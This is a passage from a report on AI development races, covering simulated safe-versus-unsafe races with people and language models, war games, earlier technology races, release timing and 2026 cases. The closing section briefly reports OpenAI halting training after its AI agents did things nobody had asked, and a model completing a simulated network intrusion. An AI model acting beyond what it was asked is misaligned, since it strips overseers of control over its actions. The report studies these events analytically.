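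Researchers would also need to know what discount rates developers use and how dangerous developers think their work is. Developers' choices depend on both, whether or not their view of the danger is correct. Internal risk estimates and investment plans would be better evidence of both than speeches.

Monthly records of how a developer uses its computing power would show whether it shifts towards research when a rival gets closer. Existing records are poor; Anthropic's estimate that safety takes about 6% of its research computing relies on rough labels from a single week. Outsiders have trouble estimating even a developer's total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at about three quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year.

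The effect of safety research on the hazard will be harder to measure, because nobody can count the catastrophes it prevents. Gan proposes tracking how much particular pieces of safety work lower the hazard that assessors report. This method would still rely on the assessors' judgment, but their estimates would at least concern real systems.

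## What people and AI models do in simulated races

Good records of how developers divide their effort are scarce, so some researchers set up small simulated races and watch how people or AI models play them. Two recent experiments build on the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Developers in this model copy whoever is doing well, rather than working out their best choice as the equilibrium models above assume.

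### Strategies that spread by imitation

In the model, 100 developers race each other in pairs. A race takes a fixed number of development steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Every step also brings a small reward. A safe developer pays for precautions at each step. An unsafe one avoids that cost and moves *s* times as fast. A developer that never takes precautions has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that skips them half of the time runs half of that risk. If someone exposes the unsafe work, the developer also loses its earnings for that step.

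Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Now and then a developer compares its earnings with another's and tends to switch to whichever strategy earned more. Occasionally it tries a strategy at random.

In a short race, only the prize matters. Suppose an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If a safe developer that won alone would earn 1 per unit of time, the average earnings are:

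| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 1.5(1 − *p*) | 0.75(1 − *p*) |

Two safe developers split the prize, as do two unsafe ones, but the unsafe pair finishes sooner and so earns more per unit of time unless setbacks are common.

Developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here. But safe play spreads only once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. The second threshold is higher because a strategy tends to take over if it earns more against an evenly mixed population, and safe developers earn nothing against unsafe ones. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, the population drifts into unsafe development even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. Between 33% and 67%, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67% and 78%, it is a coordination game,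 but imitation still tends to lead to the unsafe outcome.

The copying strategy doesn't help in a short race, because it falls half a step behind an unsafe rival on the first move and never catches up. In a long race, the rewards along the way outweigh the prize, and both safer strategies then beat the unsafe one in Han and colleagues' main example, where *p* is 60%. Copying works better than unconditional safety if exposure is rare, and worse if it is common.

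Han and colleagues conclude that when the prize is near, rules against unsafe development help only between the two thresholds. Below 33%, such rules would hold back developers that gain from taking risks. The researchers count only the racers' own earnings, so their conclusion is a poor guide to regulation if an accident would mostly hurt other people.

Developers in this model don't forecast what their rivals will do. Carelessness spreads because careful developers lose races and others copy the winners. An industry could therefore end up racing even if none of its executives reasoned strategically, for example because investors moved their money to whichever company released its products first. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, adds that believing in a race can make it real, whether or not the belief is true. The model can't show this, since its developers hold no beliefs. Carelessness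 also needs many competitors and repeated races to spread by imitation, but only a handful of companies compete at the frontier of AI.

### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people play a similar race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, depending on the results. They played in pairs, each as a company competing for technological supremacy.

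In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moves a player forward 1.0 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The round also pays points:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, which makes the average length nine rounds. Whoever is further ahead at the end gets 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The chance of this private risk is

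maximum risk × (number of Unsafe choices)/(number of rounds).

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A player who lost the race ran no risk and kept the points from each round.

Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and a race ends after five rounds:

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 |
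| 3 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |

A has moved 6 steps and B 5.5, so A wins the prize and has 107.4 points. Because A chose Unsafe in two of the five rounds, the chance of a setback is 0.6 × 2/5, or 24%. So A's expected score is 0.76 × 107.4, or 81.6, while B keeps 5.6.

If B had played Unsafe in the last round, the two would have tied at 6 steps, each with 57 points and a 24% risk. Both would have had an expected score of 43.3, up from 5.6 for B and down by almost half for A.

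A player who is about to lose this game risks little by gambling, because only winners can suffer setbacks. In AI development, a company in second place can also have a ruinous accident, so the experiment may exaggerate how tempting it is to catch up by taking risks.

Always playing Safe is a poor strategy even when the maximum risk is 90%, because an opponent can open with one Unsafe move, play Safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, the opponent takes a 10% risk by doing this and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying level.

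### What the players responded to

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk to predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both treatments.

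The researchers added the 10% treatment later, after noticing that many people opened with Unsafe and then reacted to their rivals. In this treatment, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference of about eight percentage points is barely statistically significant. But the treatments ran on different dates and drew different groups of people. About 69% of players in the 10% treatment came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The difference is no longer significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

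The findings about rivals are exploratory: the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. The clearest is that players appear to copy a rival's last move. When two players are about level and one has just played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next are about 1.8 times as high if the rival has just played Unsafe. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The planned statistical model, which allows some pairs to take more risks than others throughout the race, gives a smaller multiple of 1.3 that narrowly misses significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

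The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker, although the paper takes its title from it. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind instead of level multiplies a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This effect is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis ignores the player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and players who are behind choose Unsafe slightly less often. A simpler analysis with a single effect of position finds, if anything, that players who are ahead take more risks.

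Unsafe moves put people ahead, so players who like taking risks tend to become leaders. This could hide a real tendency to take risks after falling behind. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would show whether that tendency exists.

People who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, with odds about 1.2 times as high, but this effect too falls just short of statistical significance in the fullest analysis. Together, all of these factors explain only a small part of people's choices.

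The experiment provides some evidence that people react to a rival's conduct, even in a short game against a stranger. It can't show how much rivalry contributed to the risk-taking, because everyone had a rival and the researchers never varied the strength of competition. Choosing Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did, so people might have chosen it often even without a rival. A treatment in which people developed the technology alone would help separate the effect of rivalry from that of the higher payoff.

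The game has no capability jumps or mid-race accidents, because an Unsafe move always adds exactly 1.5 steps and a setback can happen only after the race ends. The experiment therefore suggests that strategic pressure can change people's choices, but not that it changed any AI company's choices.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play this game against copies of themselves. They compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the people in the earlier experiment. These are the shares of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models with published results at each risk level (the figures for people leave out the first round):

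| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The two Claude models were more cautious than people on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. But unlike people, Opus 5 switched sharply with the level of risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. An imitation model with strong copying predicts a similar switch, from 98% Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%.

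A model can match people on average and still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted each player's moves and positions in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People's games covered all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones and all of Opus 5's fell into two.

The models also responded to different things. The researchers trained a program to predict each choice from the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. For people, the program gave the most weight to the rival's last move, at 48% of the total. The figure was 51% for Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap. The program's predictions for people were only slightly better than chance, so the 48% doesn't show that the rival's last move decided half of their choices.

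People and models differ most in their appetite for risk. Before the race, each person picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Their picks had almost no correlation with how often they later chose Unsafe (−0.015). The researchers instead gave some of the models one of six descriptions of the company's executive. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. The description works as an instruction, so this doesn't show that the models have stable preferences about risk.

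It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. The detailed comprehension test covered only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the game correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. In another test, changing the story around the game changed how Qwen played when the letter P stood for Safe, but not when Q did. The other models may have done better, but without the same checks their moves are weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

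Two of the models also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as companies were added, and the points for each round also changed with the number of companies, so these results don't show whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous. The equilibrium models give conflicting answers to that question.

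In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time, compared with 50% for players in last place. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because players who often choose Unsafe become leaders, a problem that also makes the human results harder to interpret.

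For now, this research is more informative about the models than about companies. An economist who replaced human volunteers with one of these models could get a reckless race or a careful one, depending on which model they chose and how they worded its instructions.

### War games with governments and companies

People who play Intelligence Rising have many more ways to surprise each other. It is a role-playing game in which four teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

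Each turn represents about two years. A team divides its research effort among technologies on a fixed chart and takes up to two other actions, such as passing a law or launching a cyberattack. A team can keep its plans secret. The teams commit to their plans without seeing one another's, and a facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology on the chart is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

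When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. They recruited each other's researchers and favoured projects that would speed up later research. They spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often gave it low priority themselves. Near the end, some ignored safety until the last moment, while others tried to get governments to pay for it.

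In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Players sometimes agreed to pause at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology together, someone usually broke it.

Surprises often changed who was ahead. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and teams that had neglected security could lose their lead on the final turn. American elections, which depended partly on dice, could upset agreements between countries. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which set Western companies back but didn't stop them.

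Many of these surprises were also strategic moves. A company doesn't foresee the theft of its secrets, but the thief acts because the company is ahead, and the theft matters to the company largely because it strengthens a rival. Such shocks often made the race more dangerous. A country about to lose sometimes attacked the leader to keep it from deploying its AI. Capability jumps played a smaller part, because the chart fixed in advance what research could produce. The facilitator could announce an independent discovery, and dice decided whether the final system was safe, but a team's own research rarely produced anything that wasn't on the chart.

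The three facilitators drew these lessons from their memories and from records that covered only 17 of the 43 games. They had helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They didn't run comparison games without rivals, so they couldn't test whether teams would then have waited. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. The frequency of races in the game therefore doesn't show how common races are outside it.

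The refusal to delay deployment is more informative, because the facilitators offered a clear alternative and many of the players knew the subject. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and four groups came from AI companies. Knowing about the danger did not make these players wait. But they were near the end of a game that rewarded reaching the most advanced AI, and a disaster would not have harmed them in real life, so real executives might be more careful.

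## Whether developers react to rivals: release dates and earlier technology races

In the simulated races, little changed between rounds except the rival's moves. Real developers also respond to changes that affect them all, such as cheaper chips, so two model releases in the same week don't prove that one developer hurried because of the other.

One way to tell whether firms are reacting to rivals or to a shared cause is to measure that cause and subtract its effect. Another is to check whether firms that face the same cause but have less reason to care about rivals behave differently. Economists have tried both methods on older industries.

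### Drug research

Economics textbooks often illustrate racing with two drug companies trying to patent the same molecule. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested whether drug companies actually race this way. They used confidential records covering more than 17 years from ten American and European manufacturers that together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records listed spending by narrow research programme, such as a single class of blood-pressure drug. This detail matters because two companies with equal budgets may be working on different diseases.

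*Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (1999), Cockburn's chapter in a collection from OHE, a British health economics institute, uses a gold rush to explain the test. When somebody finds gold in the Yukon, others rush there, and the more they dig up, the less is left. If drug companies race in the same way, their spending in the same field should rise together, and one company's success should make its rivals' research less productive.

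The first sign of a race could come from scientific opportunity alone, since a newly discovered enzyme would attract companies that weren't watching each other. Cockburn and Henderson therefore tried to measure scientific opportunity. In their most successful attempt, they took the 100 most cited life science papers of each year and treated each one as an event that might prompt companies to invest. They also accounted for demand.

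The correlation between companies' spending was weak, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for scientific opportunity. They found no correlation between yearly changes in spending either. The best predictor of what a company spent on a programme was what it had spent the year before, because companies seldom start or end programmes and usually fund them steadily for three to five years.

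Cockburn and Henderson found the opposite of the second mark. A company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured in important patents per dollar, was about 2% more productive itself. They take this as evidence that companies learned from each other's results.

This counts against the simplest picture of a race, in which one company spends more because another did, but it doesn't show that companies ignored their rivals. In the OHE volume, Cockburn points out that a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equal opponent may sensibly give up. If a rival's burst of spending makes some companies try harder and others drop out, the two responses could cancel out on average. The study also covers only drug discovery, and companies might watch each other more closely during clinical trials, when a launch is near.

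Drug research also offers many prizes, because a company that comes second can still sell a similar drug that suits some patients better. The result is more a warning about AI than a forecast. Experts had long treated the drug industry as a prime example of racing, but the shared cause explained most of the apparent race once somebody measured it.

### Disk drives, proteins and copying

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997), by contrast, found that computer disk drive firms that trailed the leader innovated more than the leader did. This fits the economist Jennifer Reinganum's theory that a leader gains less than a follower from a better product, because much of what the leader sells replaces its own older one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has 70% of the market, a follower has 30%, and whoever makes the next good drive will have 80%. The leader would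 gain 10 percentage points by making it, and the follower would gain 50.

Copying could also explain the pattern, since it makes catching up easier than going first. Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was also weaker where rivals should matter less, such as among firms that made drives for their own use. If copying were the whole explanation, it should have helped those firms just as much. They may have differed in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence of strategy than the main result.

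Not all of a leader's slowness is a response to rivals. Igami, who studied disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998, estimates that reluctance to undercut their own products explains at least 51% of established firms' delay behind new entrants, despite strong motives to get in first. AI developers seem to have less of this reason to wait. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses weekly sales from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to AI models. It finds that newer models from rivals take about four fifths of the market share that a leading model loses in its first year, while the developer's own newer models take between a tenth and a third, depending on the method. (The methods differ, so the shares need not add up to one.)

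The most relevant comparison for safety comes from biology. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied scientists who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database that scores each structure's quality. More promising proteins attracted more competition, and scientists completed their structures faster but at lower quality. In the most competitive cases they were two months faster, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. Since those scientists work on the same kinds of protein with the same tools, the difference suggests wanting to be first was part of the cause.

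AI has no such comparison group. One example would be a public laboratory that builds frontier models on the same chips but gains nothing from being first. If that laboratory tested its models for longer than companies did, and the difference grew whenever the race between companies was close, the case that companies rush because of their rivals would be much stronger.

Firms can also match a rival because they learn something from its choice. Machokoto et al. studied 4,545 American firms between 1968 and 2018 and found that firms' innovation follows that of their peers, more closely where competition is stronger. This contrasts with the drug study, but firms also tended to follow peers that seemed better informed. A developer that sees a new training method succeed elsewhere may adopt it because it now knows the method works, even if the rival poses no threat.

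### What strategic models predict about release dates

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* includes a model of when AI developers release new systems. Two identical developers share a research frontier that advances at a steady rate. Each month, each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a system at the frontier or lets its current one age. Customers choose among the two developers and a freely available alternative, and the paper uses data from the marketplace to estimate how sensitive they are to quality.

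The paper illustrates the incentive to release with a market of three developers that are level and have 27% each. One that moves ahead by about three and a half months' worth of progress gets 46%, and one that falls behind by as much gets 14%. Because moving ahead gains more than falling behind loses, a developer would rather leapfrog its rivals than keep level with them. With two developers, the results depend on how much a release costs:

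| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's yearly revenue | Releases per developer per year | Median months since the rival's release | Changes of lead per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.6% to 0.8% | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 | 2.4 |

Between 1% and 3%, the model has no equilibrium of this simple kind, because each developer's best plan keeps changing in response to the other's. When such an equilibrium exists, the two developers never release in the same month. Releasing an AI model at the same time as a rival's equally good one wins no lead, so a developer that watches its rival avoids the rival's release date.

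Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, uses another strategic model and reaches the opposite conclusion. In the model, two firms' systems improve with time, and whichever firm releases first gets the larger share of the market. Qi concludes that both will release early and at the same time, and calls November 2025 the most striking confirmation of this. xAI's Grok 4.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 all appeared that month. Qi says the releases came within six days, but the dates given in the paper run from 12 to 24 November.

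The model doesn't support this prediction, because it implies one early release and one much later. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm gets 70% of the market and the early release comes at time 0.38, while a firm with no rival would wait until 2.40. If both firms release at 0.38, they split the market and each earns about 0.15. If one waits until 2.40 instead, it gets only 30% of the market, but with a much better product, and earns about 0.21. Each firm would therefore rather release second than at the same time as its rival.

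Chance could also have produced the November cluster. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* counts 30 frontier releases in the 116 weeks from February 2024 to May 2026. It classes a release as frontier if the model is among the most capable tenth of those on sale. If 30 releases fell at random over that period, there would be about a one-in-five chance of four landing within 12 days of each other. A cluster is therefore weak evidence of racing, and the better of the two strategic models predicts that releases will be spaced apart.

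The data don't fit that model closely either. The lead in weekly revenue changed hands eleven times, or about five times a year, but Anthropic held it in 106 of the 116 weeks, whereas identical developers would hold it equally often. Anthropic made eight frontier releases, or about 3.6 a year, which is closest to the second row of the table, where a developer releases two months after its rival. Anthropic's median gap was one week. That difference isn't a fair test of the model, which moves in whole months and gives each developer only one rival, while Anthropic has several.

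### One week, compared with chance

The more often rivals release, the shorter the typical gap between an Anthropic release and the last rival release before it, even if no developer is reacting to another. Suppose rivals release at random, *k* times a year on average. The chance that none of them has released in the past *t* weeks is then exp(−*kt*/52). This falls to one half when *t* is 52 × 0.693/*k*, so the median time since the last rival release is about 36/*k* weeks.

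Anthropic's rivals made 22 of the 30 frontier releases, or 9.9 a year. At that rate, the median gap would be 3.7 weeks by chance. Anthropic's actual gap was shorter, at one week.

With only eight releases, the result could still be due to luck. For the median to be one week, about five of the eight must have come within a week of a rival's release. The probability of that happening by chance is about 0.5% if "one week" means seven days or less. But much of the paper's data is weekly, so two releases recorded one week apart may actually be almost two weeks apart. If so, the probability rises to about 7%.

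The count of rival releases is also uncertain. The paper says it uses one definition of a frontier model throughout, but its analysis of how models lose market share includes 53 of these models from the same archived weeks. If Anthropic's gaps were measured against a list of 53, about 45 of them released by rivals, the gap expected by chance would drop to 1.8 weeks, and a median of one week would be unremarkable. The evidence that Anthropic releases models unusually soon after its rivals do is suggestive at best.

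Even a gap that chance couldn't explain might have a shared cause, such as a new generation of chips. A better test would compare how often Anthropic's releases come just before a rival's with how often they come just after. If hardware bunches releases together, the two should be about equally common. If Anthropic reacts to rivals, more of its releases should come in the weeks after theirs, and if rivals react to Anthropic, more should come in the weeks before. The paper gives only the time since the last rival release, but its release calendar would allow the comparison.

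The sales data give some reason to doubt that developers need to respond to each rival launch. An existing model's share of revenue falls by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by about 21% in the rare four-week periods without such a release nearby. The comparison is rough because many of the periods without a rival release belong to models far from the frontier. Customers also switch slowly, with about a third of a new rival's effect appearing within three weeks and two thirds within about two months.

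Losses like these come from a steady stream of competing models, so a developer can keep up by releasing often on its own schedule. The paper estimates that a developer that stopped releasing would lose share at a rate of about 87% a year. Competition can therefore set the general pace of releases without any developer responding to a particular launch. This is still a strategic driver, because a developer with weak rivals could release less often, but this effect would not show up in the gaps between release dates.

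### Four apparent reactions

Individual cases can show what statistics on dates miss, such as a change of plan. In each of these four, a developer released or announced something soon after a rival's move:

| Rival's move | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google announces its chatbot Bard, 6 February 2023 | About 10 weeks |
| DeepSeek releases R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 11 days |
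| Google releases Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | Days |

**Google after ChatGPT.** Google had foreseen the technology, since it had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, though it had not made it generally available. But it doesn't seem to have foreseen how popular such a product would be, and ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI too. Google could launch Bard without inventing a new model because Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA.

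Google changed course after more than a year and a half of restraint, which is good evidence that ChatGPT caused the launch. Rivalry is less clearly the cause, because ChatGPT also showed that the public would use a chatbot despite its mistakes. Google might have drawn the same lesson even if it had not feared for its search business, but it would probably have taken longer than ten weeks to act on it. Rivalry is the natural explanation for the hurry.

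**American developers after DeepSeek R1.** The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Taboga (2026) finds in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), compared with $60 for o1-preview. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January because investors thought cheaper training might reduce demand for chips.

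OpenAI's quick release of o3-mini is weak evidence of a reaction to R1, because the company had announced the model in December and planned to launch it around the end of January. But a week after R1 appeared, Altman said publicly that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. His statement signals an intent to react, but it doesn't show which dates moved or by how much.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds no general price war after R1's release, though we might also expect American companies to cut prices if they felt threatened. In the eight weeks from the release, marketplace prices changed less often than usual, and there were only 17 price cuts among 246 paid models, including five on DeepSeek's own. However, models that had been especially expensive compared with DeepSeek's became about 9% cheaper on average.

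Some responses took longer. Taboga reports that American laboratories answered in part by releasing open-weight models, as OpenAI did in August 2025. That release looks more like a strategic reaction than o3-mini does, because it changed the kind of product the company offered. Qi describes a "market-wide acceleration" after R1, citing Nvidia's share price and the number of large models trained by mid-2025. But the share price reflects investors' fears rather than developers' decisions, and the number of large models would have grown anyway as computing power became cheaper.

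**OpenAI after Gemini 3.** In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI. According to Qi, this was a response to Gemini overtaking ChatGPT on important tests, and OpenAI moved resources away from planned products to compete. The industry expected Google to release another Gemini, but OpenAI may not have expected it to be so good. If so, the trigger was partly a capability jump, and it mattered that a rival had made it, because an equally large surprise in OpenAI's own laboratory would not have raised fears of losing customers.

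This is the best documented strategic reaction of the four, because the stated reason was a rival's position and the company gave something up. It also bears on safety, since Qi reports that companies were releasing models soon after finishing them and that managers overruled employees who asked for delays. If so, competition made companies less careful as well as quicker to release. But Qi attributes this to unnamed industry sources and doesn't say how long the employees wanted to wait or why. Some may have wanted to polish the product rather than make it safer.

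**Anthropic after Kimi K3.** Kimi K3 was also a Chinese model, but unlike DeepSeek, its maker didn't sell it at a steep discount. It ranked third on a widely used combined test score, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5. The tests cost 35% less to run with Kimi K3 than with Opus 4.8, which gave Anthropic a reason to replace Opus in particular. Taboga describes rapid product releases by American companies as a response to Kimi K3.

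The timing alone proves little, because some developer makes a frontier release about every four weeks, which gives roughly a 30% chance of one within ten days of any given date. Investors also seem to have thought that other companies were more threatened than Anthropic. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell 35%, while futures linked to Anthropic fell 1.8%. But those futures trade thinly, and a renewed war and a fall in chip stocks also affected markets on those days. Moonshot AI then had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model, which would have limited how many customers it could gain in the short run.

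Anthropic may have planned to release Opus 5 that week, or it may have had the model ready and brought the release forward. Without a launch plan dated before 16 July to show which happened, this case is the weakest of the four.

### Moving a launch or building faster

Training a frontier model takes months, so no company could have built its response from scratch in any of these intervals. At most, a developer launched something it had already finished or nearly finished. This matters for safety because moving a launch forward by three weeks takes time from the last round of testing, whereas building faster makes more capable and possibly more dangerous models exist sooner.

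The release model in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* covers only launches, because it assumes that the research frontier advances at the same rate whatever developers do. The models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh are about the speed of development, so even proof that developers respond to each other's launches within days would not confirm them.

There is less evidence that rivals change how fast developers build models. In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind and said this would speed up its progress. The first Gemini model followed in December. The merger came less than five months after ChatGPT's release and permanently changed how Google built models, but nobody can say when Gemini would have arrived without it. OpenAI's code red also moved people and resources, but they went to improving an existing product, which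 doesn't show that OpenAI trained the next model sooner.

Spending is a better guide to the speed of building, and it didn't visibly change direction when rivals surprised the industry. About two and a half weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had published plans for a combined $325 billion or so of capital spending in 2025, most of it for AI. Demand for AI chips did not fall in the following year and a half. R1 could have led companies to spend more because they faced a stronger rival, or less because it showed them a cheaper method. Steady growth is consistent with these effects cancelling out, or with companies keeping to plans they had already made, as the drug companies did.

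Developers do have a strong motive to build faster. Gan's value for a month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by exp(0.075), or about 1.08. That value doesn't come from any market, but we can estimate one from the OpenRouter sales. One unit of capability on *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*'s scale multiplies a model's share relative to a rival's by exp(2.74), and the frontier advances by about 1.06 units a year. A month's lead therefore multiplies relative share by exp(0.24), or about 1.27.

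This estimate is roughly three times Gan's value of *κ*, but it measures something narrower. Buyers on the marketplace can change models by editing one line of code, so they respond more to quality than a large company with a signed contract does. The estimate also describes sales at one moment, while the prize in Gan's model is lasting commercial leadership. A lead in capability shrinks by about 40% to 50% within a year as the other developers catch up.

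A motive that large makes it plausible that rivalry speeds up development, but it can't show that a particular training run started early. To show that, researchers would need data like Cockburn and Henderson's on drugs, with years of internal budgets from several AI companies and a separate measure of what new chips and methods made possible. They would also have less to compare, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and the industry's budgets have grown several-fold a year for reasons that all of them share.

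## Capability jumps, accidents and government orders that changed plans in 2026

Events other than a rival's launch can also change a developer's plans. In 2026 Anthropic kept a model from the general public because it was so good at finding security flaws, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, and OpenAI twice halted training after its AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. These cases are the best evidence for the view that unforeseen events drive developers' decisions. But a developer may still respond strategically to an event it didn't plan, and it may also be following a plan it wrote years earlier.

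### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers knew that models were getting better at hacking well before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Four months earlier, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's warning about its own upcoming models. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish.

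Anthropic strictly limited who could use the model. *OpenAI announces restricted access* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. While access was still restricted, Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy on what the company will do when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Landolt and colleagues point out that these frameworks determine whether a company may release a model, but not who should get it first. They model that choice as a game in which a laboratory commits to a release plan, then a defender races to patch each security flaw while an attacker races to exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually.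 The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each attempt at a step takes one round. Shipping always succeeds, and the chance of success at every other step depends on which AI model that side has.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uncertain step takes four rounds on average with the old AI model and two with the new one. If the contest lasts ten rounds and every step takes its average time, these are the results:

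| Who has the new AI model | Attacker is ready after | Patch ships after | Rounds left for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 rounds | 13 rounds (too late) | 2 |
| Both sides | 4 rounds | 7 rounds | 6 |
| Defender only | 8 rounds | 7 rounds | 2, with the patch already spreading |

Giving both sides the new AI model hurts the defender here, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete and so starts doing damage much sooner. The defender benefits only if it has better access to the model than the attacker does.

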